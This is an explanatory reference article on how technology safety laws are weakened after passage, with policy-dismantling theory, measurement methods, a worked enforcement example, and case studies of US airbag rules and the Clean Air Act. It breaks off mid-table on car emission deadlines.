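# How technology safety laws are weakened after they pass, and what makes some of them last

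## What it means for a safety law to weaken after it is passed

A technology safety law requires firms to make a product or an industrial process less dangerous, for instance by fitting restraints in cars, testing chemicals or reporting accidents. Legislators usually vote on such a law once, in public. Its effect then depends on years of further decisions, many of which can leave people with less protection than the law originally promised. Political scientists study these losses as *policy dismantling*, which means cutting, reducing or removing existing policy, including the capacity to enforce it.

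*Dismantling Public Policy* (Bauer, Jordan and colleagues, 2012), the book that gave the field its framework, counts any reduction in a policy as dismantling, as well as its complete removal. *Regulation and its metrics* (Radaelli and Rangoni, 2025) points out that subtle reductions are more common than termination and harder to see. A law can keep its title, its stated purpose and nearly all its text while protecting far fewer people than before.

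### Between the vote and the effect

A legislature usually sets an aim and tells an agency, or in the European Union the Commission, to fill in details such as which products count, what limit applies and what records a firm must keep. Writing these delegated rules can take years. Many of them rely on technical standards written by committees of engineers, often employees of the firms concerned, who decide how to measure what the rule limits. If the test method is too lenient, products can pass even when they exceed the limit in ordinary use. The law also has an application date, normally well after its passage so that firms can prepare, and whoever controls that date can move it. Once the law applies, regulators need staff and a budget to inspect firms, find breaches and impose fines.

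A law can be weakened through the measures that implement it while the legislation itself stays intact. *Many faces of dismantling* (Pollex and Lenschow, 2020) examines two EU policies on greener products: ecodesign, which binds producers, and the ecolabel, which informs consumers. Pollex and Lenschow found no sign of dismantling in the legislation, but the implementing measures for three groups of electronic equipment changed in the producers' favour, at a time when the Commission had put economic growth first in response to the financial crisis. They call this "policy dismantling in disguise". Lenschow et al. (2020) therefore advise researchers to watch implementing measures and patterns of enforcement, where the subtler shifts happen. In the United States, the executive branch can weaken enforcement of a policy that Congress refuses to change, by cutting budgets and choosing the right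 appointees, according to work summarised in *Policy dismantling at EU level* (Gravey and Jordan, 2020).

At each of these stages, the people who want a weaker rule are better placed than the people it protects. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups rarely organise when each member has little to gain. The political scientist Melnick makes a similar point about the environment: people who want clean air are numerous and disorganised, and each gains a little, while the costs of regulation fall heavily on a fairly small number of companies. Those companies have a reason to read a draft technical annex, and they employ people to do it. Public attention tends to peak around the accident or scandal that produced the law. By the time a committee is choosing a test method, most voters have stopped paying attention, and many probably assume the matter is settled.

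### Blame, drift and four strategies

The research began with pensions and benefits. *The New Politics of the Welfare State* (Pierson, 1996) argued that the politics of cutting a social programme differ from those of creating one. Politicians can claim credit for expanding benefits, but cutting them imposes losses on groups that know what they are losing, in return for gains that are diffuse and uncertain. Politicians pursuing such cuts, known as "retrenchment", therefore mostly try to avoid blame. Pierson built on *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986), which argued that politicians care more about escaping blame than winning credit because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains.

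Pierson predicts that politicians who want cuts will play one group of beneficiaries off against another, compensate the groups that matter most at elections, and seek a broad consensus to spread the blame. They will also try to make cuts less visible by making the effects hard to detect or hard to trace back to anyone. And they will face resistance from organisations that the programme itself gave rise to, an effect known as policy feedback.

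It is less certain that voters punish cuts. Wenzelburger (2014), in *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk*, cites findings that voters do not systematically punish governments that cut welfare. These findings weaken Pierson's account somewhat, but politicians only have to fear punishment to behave as he describes.

Cutting a pension hurts an organised group, but weakening a pollution limit or a testing duty relieves one. The people who lose from the weaker safety law are scattered, and they may never learn that a test would have caught the fault that injured them. Gravey and Jordan (2016), in *Does the European Union have a reverse gear?*, argue that a plan to cut farm subsidies will bring out well-organised farmers, whereas cuts to environmental rules may easily escape voters' notice because the benefits of those rules are diffuse and long-term. Gravey and Jordan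 add that politicians may even want credit for such cuts, and will then pursue them openly. We should therefore expect some safety laws to be weakened very quietly and others very publicly, though the theory alone is not enough to predict which will be more common.

Other scholars have studied how programmes weaken without open cuts. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, argued that most American welfare programmes had resisted such cuts but had still come to offer less protection. This challenged the conclusion, which many scholars had reached by the early 2000s, that welfare states were holding firm. One reason for the decline was *drift*, in which a rule's text stays the same while the world changes, so that the rule does less. The standard example, which Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015) use in *Drift and conversion*, is the US minimum wage. Congress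 did not index it to inflation, so it loses value every year that Congress does not raise it.

Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, give an example closer to safety regulation, in which an agency's number of inspectors fails to keep up with the activity it regulates. They also explain that drift suits people with unpopular aims because blocking an update is far easier than passing one and harder to trace to those responsible. To object, voters have to understand that a harm would not have occurred if the legislature had updated the rule. Drift can also happen without anyone planning it, since legislators may lack a majority for the update or have other priorities.

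Drift differs from what Hacker and colleagues call conversion, which requires someone to actively redirect an existing rule to a new purpose. For instance, corporations persuaded American courts to apply the Sherman Act of 1890, a law against business trusts, to labour unions.

Michael Bauer and Christoph Knill combined these ideas by asking, in each case, whether politicians actively decided to dismantle a policy and whether they want to hide or show what they are doing. The answers give four strategies, which Gravey and Jordan set out roughly as follows.

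| | Politicians hide it | Politicians show it |
|---|---|---|
| **No decision to dismantle** | *Dismantling by default*: a rule loses force because nobody updates or maintains it | *Symbolic dismantling*: politicians announce cuts and do not carry them out |
| **A decision to dismantle** | *Arena shifting*: a rule or its enforcement moves to another body or level of government, where it can weaken with less notice | *Active dismantling*: politicians openly cut or repeal a rule and claim credit |

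These are ideal types, and real cases move between them. In *Dismantling Public Policy*, Andrew Jordan and John Turnpenny ask whether British water policy went from default to symbolic dismantling, and other contributors ask whether Spanish child benefits went from default to arena shifting.

The right-hand column is particularly hard to sort, because an active attempt that fails looks a lot like a gesture. In late 1992 the British government listed 37 EU directives and regulations, and 34 proposals for new ones, that it wanted to cut back or scrap. Gravey and Jordan place such cases on a scale from symbolic to active. Commissioning a report on red tape is at the symbolic end. Each concrete step, such as winning over other governments or getting a specific law into the Commission's work plan, moves the attempt towards the active end. They judge the early EU attempts symbolic, and think later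 ones failed because they lacked a coalition. A headline about deregulation is therefore weak evidence that any rule has changed.

### How researchers measure weakening

*Measuring environmental policy change* (Knill, Schulze and Tosun, 2011) proposes tracking what governments decide by counting changes in the rules themselves, along two dimensions. It rejects using results such as pollution levels or accident rates for this purpose, because emissions also rise and fall with the economy and the fuel mix, and nobody knows how long a new limit takes to work. The crudest method is to count pages of regulation. As Radaelli and Rangoni observe, a single page can contain a strict prohibition, so page counts are a poor measure of what firms must do.

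*Density* is the number of policies in a field and the number of instruments that serve them. For example, limits on sulphur dioxide and on lead are two policies, while a legal standard, a tax and a permit scheme for sulphur dioxide would be three instruments of one policy. *Intensity* is how demanding the instruments are. It includes their strictness, such as the permitted level of a pollutant, and their scope, meaning the firms, activities and periods they cover. If a government raises the minimum size of power plant that an emission standard applies to, the standard is as strict as before but fewer plants have to meet it.

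Knill and colleagues applied this to clean air rules in 24 rich democracies from 1976 to 2003, covering 20 policy targets and 12 types of instrument. They counted each tightening or addition as one expansion and each loosening or removal as one dismantling, and used the difference between the two totals to find the overall direction.

Bauer and Knill later added *formal intensity*, the capacity to carry a rule out. Radaelli and Rangoni describe it as the agency's money, staff and organisation, and the procedures needed to implement the rule properly. This is arguably the most important addition for safety laws, and it is also the hardest to score. Gravey and Jordan left it out of their 2016 count of EU environmental reforms because changes in it are very hard to interpret without deep knowledge of how each country implements its laws. Counts that leave it out will miss a law that stopped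 working because the agency had too few staff.

The counts have other limits. The 2016 scheme gives every change the same value, so a trivial loosening counts as much as a serious one. Some parts of a law can also weaken while others strengthen. Between 1984 and 2006, EU rules on waste shipments lost four instruments and gained 30. Governments may even increase density while reducing intensity. Knill and colleagues give the example of a country that must adopt a new environmental law under a treaty and compensates the affected firms by easing other burdens on them.

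### Five routes of weakening

Bauer and Knill's strategies describe what politicians are trying to do, and density and intensity describe how much changes, but none of these lists what officials and legislators can do to a statute. The five routes below are this reference's own synthesis, and none of the works above presents them in this form.

| Route | What happens | Measure it affects | Strategy it usually serves |
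|---|---|---|---|
| **Postponement** | Someone moves the date from which a duty applies | Scope, in time | Active dismantling, or arena shifting |
| **Narrowing** | A changed definition, threshold or exemption covers fewer products or firms | Scope, in products and firms | Active dismantling, or arena shifting |
| **Lighter duties** | Coverage stays, but those covered have to do less or face a smaller penalty | Strictness, sometimes number of instruments | Active dismantling, or arena shifting |
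| **Enforcement shift** | Checks or penalties pass to a body with less capacity, independence or will, which may be the regulated firm itself | Formal intensity | Arena shifting |
| **Drift** | The text stays put while the world changes, so the rule does less | None on paper | Dismantling by default |

These routes match Bauer and Knill's types only loosely in places. Postponement, narrowing and lighter duties count as active dismantling when a legislature votes for them openly and politicians boast about it. The same change made in a delegated rule or a technical standard is closer to arena shifting, since the effective decision has moved to a body that few people watch. A legislature can also bury a change in a long bill on another subject. This doesn't fit easily into Bauer and Knill's table, because the decision is hidden but hasn't moved to another arena. Conversion sometimes reinterprets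 a law so that it covers less, which counts as narrowing. Symbolic dismantling has no matching route because politicians announce a change but the rule stays the same, although firms that believe the announcement may stop preparing to comply.

### A worked example

Suppose a law requires an independent safety test for every new product of a certain kind. Firms launch 100 of these a year, spread evenly. A test costs €60,000. Inspectors check 20 of the 100 products each year, always notice a missing test, and fine the firm €500,000 for each one. These numbers are invented.

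If the legislature postpones the duty by 16 months, about 133 products (100 × 16/12) go on sale without a test during the delay, which is a large but one-time loss.

Suppose instead that the duty starts on time, but a new definition cuts the number of products it covers from 100 a year to 65. After 16 months, about 47 products have escaped testing, compared with 133 under the delay. But the narrowing has no end date, and at 35 products a year it exceeds the delay's total after a little under four years.

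Enforcement can be measured by the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. At the start it is 0.20 × €500,000 = €100,000, so a firm that thinks only about money will pay €60,000 for the test. If budget cuts reduce the inspections from 20 to 5, the expected penalty falls to 0.05 × €500,000 = €25,000. Skipping the test now saves the firm €35,000 on average, so it stops testing. All 100 products a year could go untested, even though the text of the law has not changed. To restore the incentive at that inspection rate, the legislature would have to raise the fine above €1.2 million. Halving the fine while keeping all 20 inspections, a case of lighter duties, has a similar result because the expected penalty falls to €50,000, which is also less than the price of the test.

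Drift weakens a law without anyone deciding to weaken it. Suppose the number of launches grows by 20% a year while inspectors still make only 20 checks a year. In the fourth year, firms launch about 173 products, the chance of a check is below 12%, and the expected penalty is about €58,000, which is now less than the cost of testing.

Real firms also worry about lawsuits and their reputation, and many obey the law because it is the law, so compliance would not collapse this neatly. Still, the calculation suggests that the size of a change on paper is a poor guide to how large its effect will be.

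### Erosion or correction

Some amendments deserve to pass, because legislators make drafting mistakes and regulators learn things after a law is passed. A *correction* repairs a fault in a rule without reducing the protection the legislature intended, while erosion reduces that protection. Telling them apart takes three pieces of information.

One standard for judging erosion is the law's original aim, as stated in the statute and the legislative record. By this standard, an amendment does not erode the law if the people it was meant to protect remain as safe as before, regardless of how the number of rules changes. Gravey and Jordan give the example of one framework directive that replaces six separate directives. Their scheme scores this as a reduction in density, though the change may only consolidate existing rules. The EU's 2006 revision of its bathing water rules is harder to judge.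 It removed 26 instruments, including mandatory values for pH and phenols, and added 10. Counting instruments cannot establish whether the 10 protect swimmers as well as the 26 did.

New evidence can also justify changing a law. If the required test is found to give a different answer each time, that is a good reason to change the test. An argument that legislators heard and rejected before the vote is not new, even if a later legislature likes it better. If compliance turns out to be far more expensive than anyone estimated, that can be a sound reason to ask less of firms. But doing so still gives up some protection to lower costs, so it is misleading to call it a correction.

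When a protection is removed, another rule may cover the gap, as happened in part in Mexico. The federal government dismantled a childcare programme for working mothers in 2019 and replaced it with a much more limited scheme. González-Viveros and López Guerra (2025), in *Policy dismantling and its ripple effects on local policy-making*, studied ten local governments that started their own programmes, some nearly identical to the old one. They warn that these programmes remain fragile because of small budgets and political turnover. So a substitute should count only if it is in force when the old protection ends, covers roughly the same people and is funded, none of which is true of a promise of future guidance.

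The 16-month postponement from the example can be either a correction or erosion. Suppose the legislature has the same aim as before but delays the test because it has learned that no laboratory can yet perform it. If firms must file their own safety data in the meantime, the delay is mostly a correction. If they don't have to do anything, 133 untested products reach the public, and for those products the delay is erosion, even though the legislature had a good reason for it.

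Defenders of an amendment often object that critics call every amendment erosion. The objection has some merit, because a group that fought for a law tends to defend all of its original text, even the parts that do not work. Beland and Powell also find little agreement among scholars on how large a policy change must be to count as significant. The law's aim can also be disputed, since legislators who voted for the same bill may have wanted different things from it.

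But the opposite habit is at least as common, because governments that want to weaken a rule have good reason to present the change as a repair. In the EU, Gravey and Jordan report, the British government justified its 1992 list by subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the lowest suitable level, and Germany soon afterwards cited proportionality and competitiveness instead. Either side's label is therefore weak evidence of what an amendment does. The three-part test will leave some amendments undecided, and it is better to say so than to force them into a category.

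Four questions apply to each of the eight laws below:

- **What changed?** The answer names the route or routes, and says whether the change was erosion, correction or some of each.
- **Who decided it?** This may be a legislature, an agency, a court, a standards body or a firm, and in cases of drift it may be nobody.
- **How visible was the change?** A recorded vote after a public debate is at one extreme, and a line in a budget or an inspection that never takes place is at the other.
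- **What stopped it, or failed to?** Candidates include a court ruling, a clause in the law itself, an organised group with something to lose, and a disaster that brought public attention back.

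## Automatic crash protection in American cars, 1969 to 1998

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208 sets out how new American cars must protect their occupants in a crash. The Department of Transportation issued it in 1967, under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, and at first it required only seat belts. Few people wore them. In July 1969 the department proposed *passive restraints*, devices that protect occupants without their having to do anything. It mainly had in mind airbags, which inflate from the steering wheel and dashboard in about a twentieth of a second. A requirement for airbags in every new car and light truck took full effect in September 1998, 29 years later.

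The 1966 Act left the content of safety standards to the Secretary of Transportation, who delegated the work to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A new secretary could therefore change the rule without a vote in Congress, and between 1976 and 1984 four of them did. Writing for the Supreme Court, White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co*, counted about 60 rulemaking notices on the subject. These were the main steps:

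| When | Step | Route of weakening | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–72 | NHTSA adopts a passive restraint rule, and the date slips from January 1972 to August 1975 | Postponement | NHTSA |
| October 1974 | Congress bans a device that forces people to buckle up, and gives itself a veto | Lighter duties | Congress |
| October 1974 | NHTSA lets carmakers fit automatic belts that unlatch | Lighter duties | NHTSA |
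| 1975 | The date slips to August 1976, partly because a court had rejected the test method | Postponement | NHTSA, after a suit by Chrysler |
| December 1976 | William Coleman suspends the requirement | Postponement with no end date | The Secretary |
| 1977 | Brock Adams restores it, for model years 1982 to 1984 | None (stronger) | The Secretary, with no veto from Congress |
| April 1981 | Andrew Lewis delays it by a year | Postponement | The Secretary and the White House |
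| October 1981 | NHTSA rescinds it, leaving only ordinary belts | Lighter duties | NHTSA |
| 1983 | The department suspends it for a year after losing in the Supreme Court | Postponement | The Secretary |
| July 1984 | Elizabeth Dole restores it from 1986, unless enough states pass belt laws | Postponement, with a possible enforcement shift to the states | The Secretary |
| 1991 | Congress requires airbags | None (stronger) | Congress |
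| March 1997 | NHTSA allows airbags that inflate less forcefully | Lighter duties, mostly as a correction | NHTSA |

### The interlock and the latch

Under the 1972 version of the rule, cars built between August 1973 and August 1975 needed either passive restraints or seat belts with an *ignition interlock*, which kept the car from starting while the belts were unfastened. Most carmakers chose the interlock. Drivers hated it, and in October 1974 pressure from ordinary drivers led Congress to ban interlocks and continuous warning buzzers. Congress also required the department to submit to it any future standard that carmakers could meet with something other than seat belts, and the two houses could veto that standard.

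That same week, NHTSA made a much less visible change that let drivers unbuckle an automatic belt once and leave it that way for good. The federal appeals court in Washington recounted the history in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Department of Transportation* (D.C. Cir. 1982). By 1971 carmakers had proposed meeting the rule with automatic belts, which move into place when the occupant shuts the door. NHTSA agreed, but wanted an emergency release that would loosen the belt without separating it. In April 1974 it accepted one manufacturer's suggestion of an ordinary latch, on condition that an interlock and a buzzer pushed people to reconnect the belt. When Congress banned both devices, NHTSA could have gone back to belts that do not come apart, but it dropped the condition and kept the latch. Seven years later, the main argument for repealing the whole requirement was that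 drivers could leave the belts unbuckled.

### Three secretaries

When the Department of Transportation (1976) published five options for public comment in June 1976, Coleman was weighing objections about effectiveness, cost and people's freedom to decide how much to pay for safety. That December he found passive restraints technologically and economically feasible, but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist it, a reasonable fear after the interlock. He proposed a demonstration instead, and according to NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984), Ford agreed to build 140,000 cars with airbags and General Motors 300,000. Three insurers promised a 30% discount on medical coverage premiums to buyers of cars with passive restraints.

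Adams thought the demonstration unnecessary and issued a mandate within months of taking office. Carmakers then abandoned the demonstration. General Motors had already stopped offering airbags as an option in 1976, so for the next several years Americans could not buy a new car with one. Nobody seems to have considered at the time that the demonstration would have given Adams's successors several hundred thousand airbag cars to learn from.

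The mandate survived a lawsuit, and Congress did not veto it. Congress did bar the department from spending money to implement it in 1979 and 1980, but no requirements took effect in those years, so the ban was close to symbolic dismantling.

In February 1981, a month after taking office, Lewis reopened the question, citing the carmakers' heavy losses and falling sales. In April the White House press office announced the one-year delay and the proposed repeal as part of a package to help the car industry, an example of active dismantling. By October, when NHTSA issued the repeal, carmakers had already spent much of the $550 million needed for the new equipment.

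NHTSA defended the repeal by comparing the rule's cost with its likely effect on belt use. In 1977 it had assumed that carmakers would put airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts, most of them detachable, in about 99% of new cars. NHTSA estimated that the rule would cost about $1 billion a year, and that belt use would have to rise by 13 percentage points, from 11% to 24%, to justify that cost. It concluded that it could not reliably predict a rise of even five points.

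### What the Supreme Court decided

Insurers sued, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against the repeal in 1982. It demanded especially strong reasons from NHTSA because it thought Congress had shown a commitment to automatic protection. In June 1983 the Supreme Court also found the repeal unlawful, but on narrower grounds. Justice White, writing for the Court, rejected that demand because Congress's failure to veto the rule in 1977 did not mean it would object to repeal in 1981.

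American courts set aside an agency's rule if it is "arbitrary and capricious". Under this fairly lenient test, the agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts connect to its choice, and judges may not substitute their own policy. The carmakers argued for an even more lenient test, on the grounds that dropping a rule was like never having made one, and courts hardly ever interfere when an agency declines to regulate.

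White answered mainly that the 1966 Act provides for the same review of orders "establishing, amending, or revoking" a standard, and that an existing rule reflects the agency's earlier judgment about how best to carry out the law, so the agency must explain a reversal more fully than a decision not to act in the first place. He accepted that agencies must be free to adapt their rules to changed circumstances. But those circumstances might equally call for a stricter rule, so an agency cannot justify a repeal merely by citing them.

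NHTSA failed this test because of what it had left out:

- **Airbags alone.** If people would detach automatic belts, the obvious response was to stop accepting those belts and require airbags, which NHTSA still considered effective. Its statement did not contain a sentence on this option. The government's lawyers offered reasons in court, but White held that only reasons the agency itself had given could count.
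- **Belts that do not detach.** NHTSA had approved a continuous belt in 1978 that spools out in an emergency, and had found it safe. In 1981 it lumped this belt together with the interlock as a device that compels use, and never explained why the public would react to both in the same way.
- **Inertia.** An ordinary belt needs fastening on every trip, whereas a detachable automatic belt, once reconnected, keeps working until someone undoes it. Between 20% and 50% of motorists wore belts some of the time, so NHTSA had to consider whether such people would now be protected more often.

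All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had to explain why it dropped airbags and continuous belts, but they split five to four on detachable belts. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four in the minority, thought NHTSA had adequately explained its doubts about those belts. He added that a change of administration is a perfectly reasonable basis for reassessing a rule's costs and benefits, within the limits Congress has set.

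The ruling sent the matter back to NHTSA, which remained free to repeal the rule again if it gave better reasons. The ruling didn't require airbags or any other passive restraint. White wrote that NHTSA had enough justification to suspend the standard while it reconsidered, and the department promptly suspended it for a year. The duty to give reasons therefore protects a rule much better against repeal than against delay. It also binds only agencies, because American courts don't require Congress to give a reasoned analysis when it repeals a law.

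### The rule with a trap door

Dole's rule of July 1984 required passive restraints in 10% of each carmaker's new cars from September 1986, 25% a year later, 40% the year after that, and all of them from September 1989. Adams's schedule would have covered every new car by September 1983, so the repeal and its aftermath delayed full coverage by six years.

This time the department considered requiring airbags and decided against it. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* lists the reasons, including an extra $320 on the price of a car, public fear of bags going off by accident, and difficulty protecting small children. The courts accepted the decision. Carmakers could still choose detachable belts, but during the phase-in each car with an airbag counted as one and a half cars towards the quota.

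The rule also contained a clause, which critics called a trap door, that would end the passive restraint requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat-belt laws by April 1989. There was a serious case for this trade, although the country could have had both belt laws and passive restraints. A belt law applies at once to every car on the road, whereas new equipment spreads only as people replace their cars. NHTSA estimated that belt laws covering two-thirds of the population would save 1,900 to 2,410 lives a year if 40% of people there buckled up, while automatic belts in all cars would save 520 to 980 if use reached only 20%.

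The clause never took effect. The D.C. Circuit noted in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Dole* (1986) that twenty states with 60% of the population had belt laws, but apparently none of the laws met the federal conditions. Some set the fine too low, or let police ticket only drivers they had stopped for something else. Minnesota's legislature added a section to its law, *Seat Belt; Declaration Of Policy* (1986), stating that nobody should use the law to rescind the federal requirement.

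Carmakers at first complied mostly by installing automatic belts, which 91% of the complying cars had in model year 1987. Then buyers began to prefer airbags, and in mid-1988 Chrysler committed to switching. The industry was already moving to airbags when Congress passed a law in 1991 requiring them in 95% of cars from September 1996, in all cars a year later, and in all light trucks from September 1998. Carmakers had airbags in all new cars a year early, so the law probably did less to spread airbags than to protect the requirement, which a future secretary could no longer repeal alone.

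### Insurers as defenders of the rule

The people passive restraints would save were unlikely to organise. But insurers pay for many crash injuries, so losses spread across thousands of families are concentrated in a few large firms. In 1981 NHTSA estimated that raising belt use from 11% to 60% would eventually cut insurance premiums by $4.3 billion a year.

This gave insurers a motive to sue and the money to do it. It also helped with *standing*, the requirement that whoever brings a case has been harmed by the decision or is about to be. State Farm and the National Association of Independent Insurers led the challenge to the 1981 repeal, joined by several individuals and a car owners' group. The Center for Auto Safety, Public Citizen, doctors' organisations and even the car workers' union filed supporting briefs. But it was the insurers who pursued the case through the appeals court and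 the Supreme Court, and then challenged Dole's rule.

In that last case, the challengers argued that the trap door would cost lives, slow the development of better restraints, and hamper their lobbying for state belt laws, because success in the states could end the federal rule. The D.C. Circuit held that the challenge was premature because the clause would probably never take effect, and that uncertainty about lobbying strategy was not a serious enough hardship to justify immediate review.

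The insurers' interests also differed from those of their policyholders. The insurers challenged only the trap door, while New York State argued alone, and unsuccessfully, that the department should have required airbags. In a letter about a belt-law bill in Alaska, State Farm and Allstate supported the belt law but opposed a clause forcing them to cut rates by 5%. They wrote that their losses had not changed significantly in most states with belt laws. That claim is hard to reconcile with the savings NHTSA had predicted, and the letter suggests that insurers preferred to benefit from safety rules without a legal duty to pass the savings on.

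### What the delay cost

Early estimates of what airbags could do were far too high. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a review published by NHTSA, compares those estimates with what happened on the road.

| Year of estimate | Reduction in risk of death for an unbelted occupant | Lives saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 32% | 9,000 |
| 1977 | 40% | 9,000 |
| 1984 | 20% | 4,570 |
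| Measured by 2001 (drivers) | 14% | – |

The estimates from the 1970s assumed that airbags would prevent nearly all deaths in frontal crashes at up to 35 mph, because test dummies survived such crashes. In 1984 two analysts separately reviewed about 800 deaths of unbelted people in front seats. They concluded that airbags would probably not have helped in 72% to 77% of these cases, for example because the victims had hit the side of the car or been thrown out. The opponents who questioned the airbag's effectiveness in 1976 were largely right about the numbers.

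The 1984 analysis implies that fitting airbags to one full model year of cars would save about 3,700 to 8,500 people over the life of those cars, if nobody wore belts and the airbags cut the risk of death by 20% to 40%. Scaling the lower figure to the measured 14% reduction in risk gives about 2,600. This calculation is crude, but the result is not far from NHTSA's 1997 estimate that airbags would save more than 3,000 lives a year once every car and light truck had them. Each year's delay in a full airbag requirement therefore probably led to 2,000 to 3,000 more deaths, most of them years later.

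No rule before 1991 required airbags, and in 1981 carmakers planned to install automatic belts instead. Based on the 1984 figures, six model years without automatic belts would mean roughly 3,000 to 6,000 more deaths if the belts would have raised seat belt use only to 20%, and 30,000 to 45,000 more if they would have raised it to 70%. The number of deaths caused by the 1981 repeal therefore depends almost entirely on whether people would have left the belts connected.

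Carmakers eventually sold 31 million cars with automatic belts, with mixed results. In 1987 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety looked at 253 parked cars with automatic three-point belts, which cross both lap and shoulder, and found over 99% of the belts unbuckled. NHTSA's pessimism in 1981 was justified for these belts, and the inertia the Court had pointed to made little difference. But of 753 automatic belts that crossed only the shoulder, over 95% were still connected. Shoulder-only belts cut the risk of death by 32% when used, compared with 45% for three-point belts. That was a considerable benefit when only 11% to 14% of people wore ordinary belts, as in the early 1980s. The benefit had shrunk a good deal by 1991, when state laws had raised the use of ordinary belts in recent models to 56%.

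### The airbags that killed children

Supporters of delay had also warned that airbags might injure people, and in the 1990s some did. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1997) reports that by February 1997 airbags had killed 38 children, two adult passengers and 21 drivers in fairly slow crashes. Ten of the drivers were no taller than five feet two inches. Airbags had saved an estimated 1,828 people over the same period, but only 189 of these were passengers, so passenger airbags had killed one child for about every five people they saved.

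The standard itself was part of the cause. Carmakers had to show that an unbelted dummy could survive a crash into a barrier at up to 30 mph, which required a bag that inflated very fast. A baby in a rear-facing seat, or an unbelted child thrown forward by braking, was close to the dashboard when the bag burst out. Dole had cited the problem of small children in 1984, but the years of delay did little to solve it, perhaps because too few airbag cars were on the road for anyone to see how children were getting hurt.

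In March 1997 NHTSA let carmakers replace the barrier crash test for unbelted dummies with a gentler sled test, so that they could quickly reduce the force of air bags. It expected them to cut the force by 20% to 35% on average. Most commenters, including carmakers and several safety groups, supported the change, but the Center for Auto Safety and a parents' coalition objected that a lenient test would lead to more adult deaths. Carmakers wanted the change to be indefinite, but NHTSA made it temporary while it worked on requirements for air bags that adjust to the occupant's size and position.

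This change formally required less of carmakers, who had proposed the test. But it was mostly a correction when judged by the law's original aim, because it responded to new evidence of deaths. The objectors' fear was reasonable, but Kahane reports that later studies found little or no change in the airbags' overall effectiveness. Between 2003 and 2006, carmakers phased in airbags that either stay folded when a child is in the seat or inflate at low force.

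## The US Clean Air Act since 1970

The Clean Air Act of 1970 is the main US federal law against air pollution. It covers cars, factories and power plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) carries it out. Congress wrote some of the Act's strictest limits and their deadlines into the statute, whereas the 1966 car safety law left the content of standards to a cabinet secretary. Industry won many postponements, but the core of the law lasted half a century. The Environmental Law Institute's *Rupturing the Air* (2025) describes a "Clean Air Consensus" that supported the law and peaked in 1990, when George H. W. Bush, a Republican who had campaigned on cleaner air, backed ambitious amendments. The consensus has since broken down, and the EPA now argues that the Act gives it no role in controlling greenhouse gases.

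### Limits based on health alone

The Act requires the EPA to set national limits on common pollutants such as ozone and soot. Each limit must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". States then choose how to meet the limits, and they can consider cost when deciding, for instance, whether to restrict factories or traffic.

Business groups sued after the EPA tightened its standards for ozone and soot in 1997, arguing that the agency should weigh costs as well as health when it sets the limits. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. Justice Scalia pointed out that other parts of the Act explicitly tell the EPA to consider cost, and he would not read the same permission into a clause that mentions only health.

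This ruling takes away industry's most natural argument, that a limit is too expensive, which someone could make against almost any limit. An administration that wants a looser limit has to argue that people would be safe breathing dirtier air, and the evidence on soot has mostly shifted against that claim. Critics reply that some pollutants may have no safe level, so a limit based purely on health would have to be zero. Justice Breyer answered in a separate opinion that the Act does not require the EPA to eliminate every risk. That is sensible, but it leaves the EPA to decide how much risk to allow without admitting that cost played any part.

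The Act also requires the EPA to review each limit every five years, with advice from independent scientists, so that the limits don't become outdated. The agency often misses this deadline.

### How a citizen suit works

Anyone can sue the EPA for failing to do something the Act clearly requires, or sue a polluter for breaking a limit. A suit over a missed deadline usually goes like this:

1. A group finds a duty with a date that has passed, and sends the EPA formal notice.
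2. The EPA has 60 days to act before the group can file a case in a federal district court.
3. The two sides rarely dispute that the EPA is late, so they mostly argue about how much more time it needs. Many agree on a schedule, which the judge then approves.
4. If they can't agree, the judge sets the date. The court can enforce it, and can make the government pay the group's legal fees.

One such suit led to the soot standard at issue in *Whitman*. The EPA had last revised its limit on airborne particles in 1987 and was late with the next review. The American Lung Association sued, and in 1994 a federal judge in Arizona ordered the EPA to finish the review. The agency issued the first national limit on fine particles, which are small enough to lodge deep in the lungs, in 1997.

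A judge can order the EPA to make a decision but can't dictate the outcome. If the EPA still does nothing, no default limit takes effect, unlike under the 1984 hazardous waste law. Cases also move more slowly when the EPA denies that it has a duty to act. According to Law360's *DC Circ. To Decide If EPA Needs Stricter Incineration Rules*, two environmental groups say the EPA has refused for 25 years to set standards for some types of incinerator.

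### California's waiver

In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but exempted California, which had severe smog and already regulated cars. California needs a waiver from the EPA for each set of standards, and the EPA must grant it unless it finds one of a few specific faults. Since 1977 other states have been able to copy California's standards, and more than a dozen have. So when a president loosens the federal rules, carmakers still have to build cleaner cars for a large part of the market.

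The EPA decides whether a fault exists, which is the weak point. Under George W. Bush it refused a waiver for greenhouse gas limits, then granted it under Obama. Trump's first administration withdrew a later waiver, and Biden's restored it.

### The 90% cut in car emissions

The 1970 Act set a deadline for carmakers to cut three pollutants from new cars by 90%. Congress based the figure on what cities needed for healthy air, and expected the deadline to force companies to develop the technology. The EPA could grant a one-year extension.

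| Pollutant | Original model year | Postponed to | Model year the 90% limit applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 1975 | 1976, 1977, 1978, 1980 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1975 | 1976, 1977, 1978, 1981 | 1981, with waivers for some models |
| Nitrogen oxides | 1976 | 1977, 1978, then a weaker limit from 1981 | Phased in from 1994 |

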